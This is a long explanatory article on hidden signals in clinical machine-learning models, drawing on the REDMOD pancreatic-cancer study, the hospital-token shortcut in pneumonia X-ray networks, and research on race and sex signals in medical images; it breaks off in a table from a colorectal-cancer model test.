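# Explaining what clinical prediction models have learned, and deciding when to use them

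## What is a hidden signal in a clinical model?

A clinical prediction model is a rule that uses facts about a patient to estimate whether they have a disease or will develop one. The facts may be a few measurements, such as age and blood pressure, or the brightness of every point in a scan. Doctors and statisticians chose what went into older rules. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past cases, often many thousands, and the rule may depend on a pattern that nobody chose. A hidden signal is information that the model's prediction depends on but that the developers and clinical experts did not specify and cannot readily see.

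REDMOD, the Radiomics-based Early Detection Model, is a recent example. A team led from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota built it to flag pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer, on CT scans that radiologists had read as normal. The team published its results in the journal *Gut* in April 2026. Doctors find more than 85% of these cancers at an advanced stage, so a warning a year or more earlier could be very valuable.

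The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* describes a program that first uses a neural network to trace the outline of the pancreas. It then computes 968 numbers from the tissue inside that outline, a technique known as radiomics. The program keeps the 40 that best track the later diagnosis without duplicating one another. It combines these into a risk score using two ordinary statistical methods: logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a probability, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

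Of the team's 1,462 scans, 219 came from people diagnosed with pancreatic cancer 3 to 36 months later, and 1,243 came from people who still had no cancer at least three years later. The team built the model, REDMOD, on 969 scans and tested it on the other 493, of which 63 came from future cancer patients and 430 from controls. REDMOD correctly flagged 46 of the 63 and wrongly flagged 81 of the 430, according to Flora's *REDMOD Flagged Pancreatic Cancer an Average of 16 Months Before Diagnosis*. The median time between scan and diagnosis was 475 days. Two abdominal radiologists who read scans without knowing the outcomes caught 38.9% of the future cancers, while the model caught 73%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the radiologists caught 23% and the model caught 68%.

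That comparison probably makes the model look slightly better than it is. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* notes that the radiologists gave fewer false alarms in some of the comparisons, and a reader who flags fewer scans will also miss more cancers. The two-year figures are based on few patients. It is also a bit odd that the radiologists caught as many as 38.9%, since the scans had no discernible mass. Either some scans showed something that an alerted reader could see, or readers flag scans more freely in a study than in a clinic.

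In one sense, we know what REDMOD responds to, because each of its 40 features has a formula, and anyone with the scan, the outline and the formulas would get the same 40 numbers. About nine in ten of the features come from images that software has first passed through a wavelet filter, which separates coarse from fine detail so that texture can be measured at each scale. The filtered features gave clearly better predictions than unfiltered ones. The developers infer that the earliest signs of the cancer are "subtle multiscale textural disruptions and alterations in local intensity gradients" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*).

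But that sentence mostly restates the formulas in words. Texture on a CT scan might change because scar tissue is forming around a microscopic tumour, because fat is replacing gland, or because the organ is inflamed. The formulas can't distinguish among these causes, so a signal can have an exact mathematical definition even when its biological cause is unknown.

### How developers train and test a model

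Training starts with past cases whose answers, called labels, are known. The computer runs each case through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. A model with enough parameters can memorise its training cases, and would then do very well on those cases but be useless on new ones. Developers therefore hold some cases back from training and test the model on them.

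In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) split the patients from two of their three sources of chest X-rays in the usual way. They put 70% in a training group, 10% in a tuning group used to decide when to stop training, and 20% in a test group held back until the end. They split by patient so that X-rays of the same person could not end up in different groups. This kind of test is internal because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. External validation tests the finished model on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it.

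Most models output a score and flag people who score above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. For REDMOD, that is 46 of 63, or 73.0%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, which for REDMOD is 349 of 430, or about 81%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so either figure means little without the other.

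AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the threshold. Take one random patient with the condition and one without:

AUROC = P(the patient with the condition scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

REDMOD's AUROC was 0.82, which means it ranks a future cancer patient above a control in about four out of five pairs. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.81 to 0.83, looks too narrow for a sample with only 63 cancers. The textbook formula for sampling error gives roughly 0.75 to 0.89, so the published interval presumably reflects some other kind of variation.

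AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. A model can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every predicted risk ruins a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. A model that assigns every patient the average risk is well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

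### Where a signal can come from, and why people cannot follow it

A pattern that no expert can see might reflect biology that medicine has not yet described. In that case, the disease or something that causes it changes the tissue in a way that shows up in the data, and the same change should appear in patients at other hospitals. REDMOD's developers believe they have found such a pattern, and the possibility of finding one is why people get excited about these models.

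A hidden signal might also be a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. Suppose a dermatology clinic photographs suspicious moles with a ruler beside them and other moles without one. A model can then score well by detecting rulers, without using any features of the skin, but it would perform much worse in a clinic that uses a ruler for every mole or for none.

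The pattern may also stand in for a characteristic of the patient, such as age, sex, income or race. Scans can contain more of this information than their readers expect, and neural networks can even predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. These stand-ins are harder to judge than a ruler in the image because they can be stable and medically relevant. Age, for example, raises the risk of most cancers. But a model that has only inferred the patient's age from the shape of an organ gives the doctor no new information, because age is already in the record. And if a group has more recorded cases of a disease because doctors test or treat it differently, the model reproduces that difference as if it were biological.

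One score can mix all of these, and the mixture can vary from patient to patient.

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction, and this too can have several causes. Often the model is simply very large. The network that Zech and colleagues used has 6,963,081 parameters, none of which means anything by itself. Other models are opaque because they are secret. A hospital may buy a risk score that is only a sum of ten terms, from a company that will not disclose the formula. The way the data were labeled can also be secret. In Zech and colleagues' study, a proprietary program had produced the pneumonia labels for one of the image collections by scanning the written reports. REDMOD is opaque for a third reason. Its features are documented and its final formula is fairly simple, but nobody knows what the features reflect in the body.

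The remedy depends on why the signal is hidden. If a company has kept the model secret, it can publish the model. If the model is too complex to understand, researchers need better tools of analysis or a simpler model. If the biology behind the signal is unknown, researchers need to do laboratory work, because publishing all the code would not explain it.

### Why a good test score does not settle which kind is present

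Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B. A model learns to tell the hospitals apart, perhaps from a mark in the corner of the image, but learns nothing about lungs. It assigns a 30% risk of pneumonia to every X-ray from A and a 2% risk to every X-ray from B.

The pooled data hold 320 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,680 without, which makes 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 possible pairs.

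| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without | Pairs | How the model ranks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | Correctly |
| Same hospital | Same hospital | 300 × 700 + 20 × 980 = 229,600 | Tie |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | Wrongly |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or about 0.76. Many published models do no better. The model is also perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the patients who get a 30% risk have pneumonia. But a doctor works in one hospital and never has to choose between a patient in A and a patient in B. Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50.

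A model that detected real signs of pneumonia could also score about 0.76 on the pooled data, so nobody can distinguish it from a model that relies on the corner marks by the score alone. Testing on held-out cases doesn't help, because they carry the same marks as the training cases. Splitting the results by hospital reveals the problem immediately, but only if someone suspects the hospital. If the giveaway were something nobody had thought to record, the results couldn't be split by it. Methods exist for auditing a dataset for such giveaways, but they also depend on what someone thinks to look for.

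REDMOD's results leave a milder version of this question open. BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* reports that controls were matched to patients by age, sex and scan date, which guards against the most obvious hidden signals, such as one group having been scanned on newer machines. The age match was loose, though, with future cancer patients averaging 69 years and controls 64. The pancreas tends to shrink and gather fat with age, so some of the texture score may track age. Age is unlikely to explain the whole result. If ages in both groups had a standard deviation of about ten years (an assumption), age alone would give an AUROC of roughly 0.64, well below REDMOD's 0.82. The groups may also have differed in why they were scanned.

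The other checks help less than they seem to. When the same person had another scan some months later, REDMOD gave the same answer for 90–92% of scans, which BMJ Group presents as a sign that the changes reliably indicate later disease. This agreement shows that the score is not noise, but a person's age bracket, build and diabetes also persist between scans, so a score based on those traits would pass this check as easily as one based on a tumour. REDMOD also correctly classified as negative about 81% of 539 patients from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 patients in a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health. These specificity figures make it less likely that the model flags scans just because they come from an unfamiliar scanner, but they don't measure how many cancers it would catch on one.

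Scores for the same task can also differ widely between studies, which is another reason to be cautious about any single one. The review *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection of pancreatic cancer* reports that an earlier model by Mukherjee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 155 future patients and 265 controls. REDMOD, which used more patients and an automatic outline instead of a manual one, reached 0.82 on the same task. Both the patients and the methods changed, so we can't attribute the drop to one cause, but its size shows how much a score depends on the dataset as well as the disease.

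Work now under way could tell the possibilities apart. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) reports that researchers are investigating whether the signal comes from the part of the pancreas where the tumour later appears. REDMOD currently scores the whole pancreas, because there was no visible lesion to train it on. If the odd texture is where the cancer later grew, age, build and scanner would be poor explanations for it.

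### Hospital tokens, image borders and asthma

The two-hospital example simplifies a real case. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's share was higher partly because its patients were sicker, since most of its images were portable scans of inpatients. The researchers thought the labels also contributed, because their software counted a Mount Sinai report as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility.

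They then trained a network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together.

| What did the ranking | Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on both hospitals | Both hospitals, pooled | 0.931 |
| Same network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Same network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Same network | Indiana (external) | 0.815 |
| Hospital's pneumonia rate, image ignored | Both hospitals, pooled | 0.861 |

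The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital, which makes no sense if the network responds only to lungs. The last row explains the difference, since predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone scores 0.861. The network did learn something about pneumonia, because it scored above 0.5 within each hospital, but the pooled score considerably overstates how much.

A separate network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to an output, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have removed the signal, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

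This shows that the images contain the hospital's identity, but not that the pneumonia network used it. This distinction comes up often with hidden signals. A model encodes a fact if the fact can be read from its internal values, and uses it if changing the fact changes the prediction. Zech and colleagues tested whether the network used the hospital's identity. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The gain on the two hospitals came from the difference in rates, since the experiment was designed to vary nothing else. The Indiana figures are less certain because that collection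 held only 39 pneumonia cases.

Patients could have been harmed if another hospital had taken the 0.931 at face value. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonias, the network wrongly flagged 29% of people without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana. The predicted risks were even less reliable at new hospitals than the rankings. When a network trained at Mount Sinai was tested on NIH patients, observed risk rose by only about 5 percentage points for every 100 points of predicted risk, so doctors who trusted the predictions would have treated many healthy people. A network trained at NIH understated the risk for Mount Sinai patients about tenfold, so sick patients would have looked safe.

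Training a separate model for each hospital would not necessarily avoid this. At Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient from emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used machines from different makers, and one set of images was archived with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

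Some COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the same fault. Early in the pandemic, several groups built training sets by taking X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so every difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data of this kind and got almost perfect AUROCs on held-out images from the same sources. On images from other hospitals, the AUROCs fell to the 0.70s. They found that the predictions depended on text markers near the image edges, the borders of the image and the patient's position, as well as on the lungs.

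A working hospital images infected and uninfected patients on the same machine with the same markers, so most of what the networks relied on would no longer separate the two groups. Doctors would have received confident scores based on little evidence. Some infected patients would have been sent to open wards, and some uninfected patients to COVID-19 wards.

External validation catches both of these faults, at least when the outside hospitals are different enough, but it would not catch some hidden signals. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" often show the tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so the network would test well everywhere. It would then miss the untreated patients it was meant to find, such as those who have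 just arrived in the emergency department.

The best-known case of this type, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, concerns asthma. In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, which doctors know is the opposite of the truth. Hospitals had sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project decided against using the neural network on patients because nobody could check whether it had learned the same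 pattern, or similar ones that the rules had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model, with a separate curve for each risk factor, to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again.

Asthma was one of the model's inputs, but the intensive care that had been keeping asthmatics alive was hidden. A system that acted on the prediction would have sent them home without that care. Testing on past records would not have revealed the danger, at that hospital or any other that treated asthmatics the same way, because asthmatics in those records did survive more often.

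## Have the best-known hidden signals been explained?

Researchers have studied two hidden signals more than most: a patient's race in X-rays and other scans, and a patient's sex in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Experts had not known that either could be detected in these images. Both are good tests of whether hidden signals can be explained, because researchers have plenty of images and can usually check the patient's race or sex in the medical record. So far, they have explained part of the sex signal fairly convincingly, but only fragments of the race signal.

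### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

A team led by Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University in Atlanta, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The team released an early version of its findings, *Reading Race* (2021), in July 2021 and the journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), in May 2022. The researchers treated race as a social, political and legal category, distinct from genetic ancestry. Most of their images came from three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and Emory's own.

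| Images | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole study | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | |
| Hand X-rays | 0.91 | |
| Mammograms, whole study | 0.81 | |

The chest X-ray scores barely changed between hospitals, so the signal is probably not specific to one hospital. By contrast, the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues did much worse outside the hospitals whose data it was trained on. But one smaller study of the signal reported an AUROC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the score was low because the study reused networks trained on other collections and retrained only their final layers.

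The team then listed facts that might give race away, and tested how well each of them predicted race without the image. Gichoya and colleagues report these results:

| Information given to the model | AUROC without the image | AUROC from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Diagnoses (Boston) | 0.61 | 0.94–0.97 |
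| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 | 0.97–0.99 |

These facts carry some information about race, but far less than the image does. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.97 means that the group averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart, while an AUROC of 0.65 means they are only about 0.55 apart. The squares of these distances add up when the sources of information are independent, so by this rough calculation, matching the image would take about 24 independent sources, each as informative as all the facts in the last row combined.

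Disease doesn't seem to explain how the networks recognise race either, because they did almost as well on X-rays with no abnormal finding. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when the team trained a network on Boston data with an equal distribution of diseases. The drop might have occurred because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, but disease may also matter more than the 0.61 suggests.

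The next experiments degraded the images to locate the signal. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The networks kept working under the low-pass filter until the images were badly blurred, and under the high-pass filter even when no anatomy was discernible. At resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels and above, the AUROC was over 0.95, and it stayed above chance even at 4 × 4 pixels.

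The team also failed to locate the signal by cropping the images. They divided each chest X-ray into nine parts, and removing any one part had little effect on performance. In most cases, performance with a single part was almost the same as with the whole image. Performance was worse with the lungs alone than with everything except the lungs, and both were worse than the full X-ray. When the team covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUROC fell but was still at least 0.67.

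This rules out any explanation that depends on one body part or one scale of detail, and it means developers can't simply crop the signal out. But the signal would also be spread over the whole image if race were correlated with how technicians take and process X-rays, since exposure and contrast affect every pixel. Gichoya and colleagues had some evidence against this, because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment, or from a single hospital location, could still recognise race. For the Boston and Stanford collections, though, they only presumed that staff imaged patients of all races the same way.

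### What later work has explained

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) casts doubt on that presumption. Using two popular collections of chest X-rays, Lotter found that technical settings for taking and processing the image influence networks trained to predict race, and that this partly reflects imbalances in the collections. This could happen within one hospital. Technicians usually X-ray a very sick patient in bed, from the front, and a patient who can stand from behind. If one racial group arrives sicker, or through a different department, the view carries some information about race even when the machine is the same. Lotter expects that many other factors contribute too.

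Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the anatomy and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. The counts alone carried information about race. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average pixel values predicted race no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), so the information presumably lies in how the shades are distributed. This narrows the possible explanations a little, but either image processing or the make-up of the body could change the distribution.

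The most ambitious claim comes from *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a Stanford group built a system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes in words how they differ. The system captions small samples from each set, proposes differences, and ranks them by how well they separate the full sets. The researchers trained a network to predict race using 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among white, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then ran RadDiff on the images that the network had classified as white or Asian with more than 95% confidence.

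Many of the differences involved medical devices and hospital practice. The white set had more implanted ports for delivering drugs, for example, and more breathing tubes ending about 3.5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. Seven of the ten leading descriptions of the Asian set stressed that the X-rays looked normal, compared with none for the white set. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction.

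That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. RadDiff describes how two sets of images differ. To show that the network depends on those differences, the researchers would have to remove the ports and tubes from the images and see whether its predictions changed. RadDiff also looks for differences that radiologists have words for, and on the group's own benchmark its first-ranked description was right only 47% of the time. Devices also fit the earlier results poorly, because a drug port can't explain why networks can identify race from X-rays of the hand, or from almost any ninth of a chest X-ray. RadDiff has probably found some real cues, but it hasn't shown how much of the signal they account for.

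The largest search so far used microscope slides of tissue. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai system in New York. The average AUROC across the organs they tested was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race, but it varied a lot between organs. For race, it was 0.79 in skin but only 0.53 in the pancreas, which is close to chance. For sex, it reached 0.97 in stomach tissue.

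Chen and colleagues measured how much of the signal some obvious explanations account for. Giving each racial group equal weight in training lowered the average AUROC for race by 0.018. Comparing patients only with others who had similar diagnoses lowered it by 0.012. Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are a less likely cause than in slides pooled from many hospitals. A stricter training method, which compared small groups of patients with similar diagnoses, lowered the average AUROC for race to 0.59. But the same method without matching by diagnosis gave 0.61, so most of the drop came from the training method rather than the matching.

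For skin, where the signal was strongest, the researchers propose pigment in the outer layer as one cause, and an earlier study by the same group also pointed to that layer. They also suggest that doctors may biopsy different groups for different reasons. They found these ideas by searching the literature with a language model and present them as hypotheses that still need testing on the slides. Pigment could explain the signal in skin but not race recognition in the stomach (0.78), so there may be no single cause.

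These studies don't show what percentage of the signal has been explained. To estimate this for chest X-rays, researchers could match patients on view, machine settings, devices, diagnosis and department, then retrain the network and see how far the AUROC falls from 0.97. The tissue study comes closest to doing this, and most of the signal remained after the adjustments for group size and diagnosis.

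### Does a disease model use the race it encodes?

Networks can be trained to recognise race from X-rays, which shows that the images contain that information. A network trained to find pneumonia may encode the same information, but this matters to patients only if the network uses it. If it used race and made more mistakes in one group, a radiologist who can't see race in the X-ray would have trouble noticing.

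Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often networks declared sick patients healthy. In the Boston collection, this happened more often to Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The networks were also less likely to declare healthy patients in these groups sick, so they were not simply worse at reading these groups' X-rays. However, the labels came from hospital records, so if doctors had overlooked more disease in these groups, the networks could have learned to do the same without using race.

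In a *Nature Medicine* study by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues, the models that predicted demographic facts most accurately also had the largest gaps in performance between groups (MIT News, 2024). The researchers suggest that the models may be using demographic shortcuts. But this is a correlation across models, and some other property of a model could produce both results.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study and the broadest test of where the gaps arise. The researchers built 117 models to detect 13 findings on chest X-rays. Each model is a logistic regression fitted to the output of an existing image network, called an encoder. They compared racial groups on AUROC and false-positive rate (one minus specificity), using the same threshold for everyone.

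| | Boston | Stanford | All patients together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 117 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives, per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 | 21 |

The last column shows the same effect as the two-hospital example. Differences in AUROC that appear when researchers pool the hospitals are not significant within either one, because the racial groups are split differently between the two hospitals.

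A model's error rates can differ widely between two groups even when it ranks patients equally well within each. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 in both groups, with scores that follow bell curves. In the first group, a threshold that catches 80% of the sick patients also flags 36 of every 100 healthy people. If everyone in the second group, sick or healthy, scores 0.3 standard deviations higher, the order of patients within that group is unchanged, so its AUROC is still 0.80. But the same threshold now catches 87% of the sick patients and flags 48 of every 100 healthy people. A fairly small shift in scores can therefore produce a gap of 12 per 100, which was the median in Boston.

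In 107 of the 117 Boston models, groups with higher false-positive rates also tended to have more of their disease detected. Among patients under 40, the typical model flagged 28% of white patients' X-rays without the finding, compared with 13% for Hispanic patients. It also detected the finding in 70% of the white patients' X-rays that had it, compared with 50% for Hispanic patients. A low false-positive rate is therefore not evidence that a model serves a group well. The differences in detection were less certain than the differences in false positives, and no difference in detection was significant within either hospital.

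These results are evidence against one way encoded race could cause unequal errors, which is by making a network worse at recognising disease in some groups. That should worsen the ranking in those groups, and Lotfinia and colleagues found no clear sign of it. They caution that a non-significant difference may still be real. In Boston the typical gap in AUROC was 0.060, and a gap generally had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

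The shift in scores is harder to interpret. A model might have learned that a disease is more common in one group and raised all of that group's scores, which would be a use of race. But a group's scores would also rise without any use of race if the group had more lung damage of other kinds or more X-rays from portable machines. View and age do not explain the whole shift, because the gap in false positives remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when the researchers held hospital, view and age fixed together.

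One comparison suggests that the shift doesn't depend on what an encoder has learned about race. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained encoder whose internal numbers were random. The median gap within hospitals was 9.3 false positives per 100, compared with 9.2 for the public encoders and 9.6 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group. This makes fixes such as rebalancing the encoder's training images look unpromising. The finished models may still use race, because random features can carry information about it and the final step learned from the hospitals' labels. To find out, researchers would have to change only the encoded race and see whether the prediction changes.

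A hospital may be able to reduce the errors without knowing their cause. Lotter reduced the underdiagnosis gap by choosing separate thresholds for different X-ray views, without referring to race. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group is more direct, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that small groups give unreliable thresholds, that the number of thresholds multiplies when race is combined with sex and age, and that people do not always report their race consistently.

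### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018 Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, in a Google-led team, published *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*. They had trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to see whether the eye held information about the risk of heart disease. The networks estimated age with an average error of about three years and distinguished male from female eyes with an AUROC of 0.97. The second result surprised eye doctors, who had no way of telling male and female eyes apart.

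The team used heat maps to look for the source. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision), which are most of the visible features in a retinal photograph. Researchers could use the maps to decide where to look, but not to determine whether men's vessels were longer, wider or darker than women's.

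In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to classify sex from retinal photographs and studied heat maps of its decisions. They then wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes differ, each of which they could check by measuring photographs. Nine of the guesses showed a significant difference on a fresh set of images, and five of those nine did so again on another set. In male eyes, the visible blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

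The second round of testing matters because testing 14 guesses may turn up a few differences by luck. It removed four of the nine. The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had guessed sex no better than chance before the training and did significantly better afterwards. This was a direct test of the explanation, because people learned to see something that only a network had been able to detect.

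This explanation is still partial. Length, branches and branching points all measure much the same thing, which is how much of the vessel network is visible. The tests showed that male and female eyes differ in these ways, but not that the model relies on those differences. Researchers could find out how much of the signal the five measurements carry by predicting sex from them alone and comparing the AUROC with the model's.

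So far, there is little evidence that sex distorts diagnosis from retinal images. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested eight models that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, and found no significant difference between men and women in AUROC, sensitivity or false positives. Their test set had only 3,000 patients, so they could have missed small differences.

### Why the search went further in the retina

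In both cases, heat maps and cropping showed researchers where to look, or that the signal was not confined to one place. Researchers made progress when they proposed a cause specific enough to measure and then checked it on other images. Gichoya and colleagues tested specific causes drawn from what doctors already knew about differences between groups, but these explained little. Delavari and colleagues based their guesses on the network's behaviour instead.

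Sex was also an easier target. It has well-understood biological effects throughout the body, so a few consistent differences in the eye are a reasonable expectation. Self-reported race has no such biological definition, and it is correlated with ancestry, income, neighbourhood and the care people receive, any of which could leave traces in an image. Those traces may well differ between a skin slide in New York and a chest X-ray in Boston. If so, each kind of image will need its own investigation.

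Researchers took five years to partly explain the signal for sex in retinal photographs. About the same time has passed since *Reading Race*, and most of the signal for race in chest X-rays is still unexplained. Clinical use of AI went ahead without these explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs in April 2018, two months after Poplin and colleagues published their results. By May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the agency had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology. Many of these devices read the same kinds of image in which researchers had found signals for sex and race, though their makers did not design them to recognise either.

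## What counts as an adequate explanation?

Before we can say that researchers have partly explained a signal, such as the one for sex in the retina, we need to know what an explanation has to do. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a plain-language hypothesis about what a model does, which must predict the model's output on the kind of case it is meant to cover. An explanation works if someone who has read it can tell whether the model will score a new scan high or low, and fails if they can't, however sensible it sounds.

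An adequate explanation has to be in plain language, because a copy of the model's code would predict every output perfectly without helping the reader understand the model. REDMOD's 40 formulas have the same problem. The explanation also has to state which kind of case it covers, because it may hold for one hospital's scans and fail on another's.

Schirris and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. In the training photographs, cows stand in meadows and camels in deserts. The model does well on similar photographs and badly on others. The explanation is that it detects the background and ignores the animal. If so, it should label a cow on sand as a camel, which anyone can check. Developers can also use the explanation to decide which photographs to collect next. An explanation can therefore be adequate even when it shows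 that the model should be discarded.

They add three criteria, which come from earlier work by two of the team:

- A good explanation is open to criticism, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong.
- It is hard to vary. Replace "meadow" with "airplane" in the cow example and the predictions fail.
- It doesn't depend on authority, so it makes no difference whether a famous pathologist, a student or a language model proposed it.

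REDMOD's developers describe their signal as "subtle multiscale textural disruptions". This account does poorly on the second criterion, because replacing it with "fine irregularities of density" would change nobody's predictions.

A heat map is not an explanation under this definition. Schirris and colleagues call it a measurement, and compare it to the view through a 19th-century microscope. Biologists could see small striped bodies inside cells, now called mitochondria, but the sight of them revealed nothing about their role in producing energy. The retinal heat maps had the same limit, since nobody could use them to predict how the network would classify a new eye. "Male eyes show more vessel branches" is a claim that can support such a prediction. (Whether heat maps are even accurate measurements is a separate problem.)

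### A test on a colorectal cancer model

Schirris and colleagues tried their definition on a model that predicts survival in colorectal cancer from microscope slides. Jiang, Hoffmeister and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end prognostication in colorectal cancer by deep learning*, had reported that the model's predictions held up across different populations, and released the trained model. The model divides a slide into square patches about a quarter of a millimetre wide, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and takes a weighted average of the lists to get one risk score for the patient. Schirris and colleagues studied the scores of single patches. A score near zero is about average, and higher scores mean higher risk.

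They used the original team's analyses to write down what the model seemed to be doing. Scores should be higher where tumour cells look very abnormal or multiply fast, where the tumour invades fat, and where its border with the surrounding tissue looks aggressive. Scores should be lower where the tissue still resembles normal bowel and where immune cells have moved in. Most cancer specialists would find this list reassuring, since it is roughly what a pathologist would look for.

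The team then built a slide viewer that runs the model on any patch the user selects. They looked for places where one kind of tissue meets another and moved the patch across the boundary in small steps. Every patch shows real tissue, but each step includes more of the feature being tested.

| Feature brought into the patch | Predicted change in score | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Down | Up |
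| Lymphocytes (immune cells) among tumour | Down | Up |
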